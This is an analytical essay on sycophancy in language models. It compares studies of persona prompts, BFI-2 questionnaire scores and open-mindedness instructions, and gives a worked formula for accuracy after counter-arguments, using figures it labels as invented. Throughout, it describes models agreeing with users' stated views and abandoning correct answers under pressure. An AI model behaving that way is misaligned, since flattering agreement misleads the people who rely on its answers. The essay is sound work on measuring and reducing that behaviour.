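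The results are more compatible than they seem because the studies made different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the ordinary assistant, while Shah and colleagues compared agreeable characters with disagreeable ones. In the nine models that showed the positive correlation, the average character was less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for sycophancy with no persona and averaged 0.05 with one. An agreeable character can therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one and still less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

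An agreeable persona may add little sycophancy because the ordinary assistant is already sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that a baseline assistant with no persona gave the answer matching the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time. An assistant told to be objective was the least sycophantic of those tested. A company that wants less sycophancy may do better to tell the model to be objective than to adjust its personality.

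The correlation of 0.87 is evidence that a questionnaire score can track behaviour within a model, but the score describes the character in the prompt rather than the model itself. A person could have rated that character from the same description. The behaviour measured was agreement with an opinion, which doesn't show that the model changed its answer, because it had not given one earlier.

### Telling a model to be open-minded

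*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* provides the most direct evidence on open-mindedness. It assigned Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini a belief and an open-mindedness level from 1 to 5. In all three models, the BFI-2 score for openness to experience was more than 40 points higher at level 5 than at level 1. The models also gave up their assigned belief more often at higher levels. The score and the behaviour therefore broadly moved together, which had not happened with an agreeable persona or a change of temperature.

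The match was weaker at the top of the scale. Llama's score peaked at level 3 and GPT-4o-mini's at level 4, so for both models the prompt with the highest score was not the one that asked for the most open-mindedness. With only three runs per level, the smaller of these drops could be noise.

Large differences in behaviour also remained under the instruction. The next table shows how often models at level 5 gave up a belief when debating copies of themselves. These models started with the correct answer to a factual question or, in the ethics cases, with the position that had won an earlier argument between people.

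| Debate | Llama 3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, one opponent | 18.4% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| Factual question, three opponents | 15.0% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| Ethics case, one opponent | 15.2% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| Ethics case, four opponents | 8.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |

At this level, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini had the same instruction and nearly the same questionnaire score, but one changed its position in about a third of the ethics debates with a single opponent and the other never did. The models differ in some way that affects how they respond to argument and that the questionnaire didn't measure.

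Bilgin and colleagues don't claim that the BFI-2 is valid for language models, and their experiment couldn't have shown that it is. If an actor plays a shy clerk one night and a loud salesman the next, and fills in a shyness questionnaire in character each time, his scores will match how much he talks on stage but won't show whether he is shy at home.

The same point in symbols, with L for the instructed level, is

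score = s + a × L

behaviour = b + c × L.

If a and c are both positive, the score and the behaviour correlate perfectly as the level changes, whatever s and b are. The correlation therefore doesn't show the relationship between s and b, which describe the model when nobody has told it how open-minded to be. A model with a high s and a low b, which praises open-mindedness but ignores evidence, could still pass this test.

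The experiment shows that questionnaire scores change with instructions, so the questionnaire is a reasonable check that a model has registered them. That is of limited use to a company that wrote the instruction itself. The questionnaire would be more useful if it could predict which of several prompts improves belief revision when their wording doesn't make the answer obvious, such as one that tells the model to be concise and another that tells it to be warm.

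### Counting changes in both directions

In these experiments, the more open-minded a model was told to be, the more often it gave up its position, whether that position had lost or won the original argument.

The researchers' own formula for belief revision leads one to expect this. In simplified form, it is

new strength = old strength + open-mindedness × force of the argument,

where open-mindedness runs from 0 to 1. Take a belief with a strength of 4 and an opposing argument with a force of −3. With open-mindedness at 0.2 the strength falls to 3.4, and at 1 it falls to 1. The calculation is the same whether the argument is sound or merely persuasive. Open-mindedness in this sense is a volume control on every argument, much as Triedman and Shmatikov call a model open-minded if arguments change its stance at all. AOT should instead lead to more movement after good arguments and less after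 bad ones.

A single sycophancy rate combines changes to correct answers with changes to incorrect ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but models went from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. Shah and colleagues describe SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that separates "progressive" sycophancy, which leads to a correct answer, from "regressive" sycophancy, which leads to an error.

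How much each direction matters depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it starts with a share p of correct answers, abandons a share a of those after a counter-argument and corrects a share c of its mistakes, then

accuracy afterwards = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × c.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and meets a counter-argument on every one. The figures below are invented.

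| Instruction | Mistakes corrected | Right answers abandoned | All answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 10% | 5% | 6% | 78% |
| Be open-minded | 60% | 55% | 56% | 48% |
| Change your answer only for a good reason | 60% | 5% | 16% | 88% |

Telling the model "Be open-minded" cuts its accuracy from 80% to 48%, even though it corrects six times as many mistakes as it does when told "Hold firm". Accuracy falls because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a prompt helps only if it makes the model correct mistakes at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right answers. For a model that starts at 95%, the ratio has to be more than 19. A study that counted every change would rank "Be open-minded" as the best instruction, and questionnaire scores might well give the same ranking.
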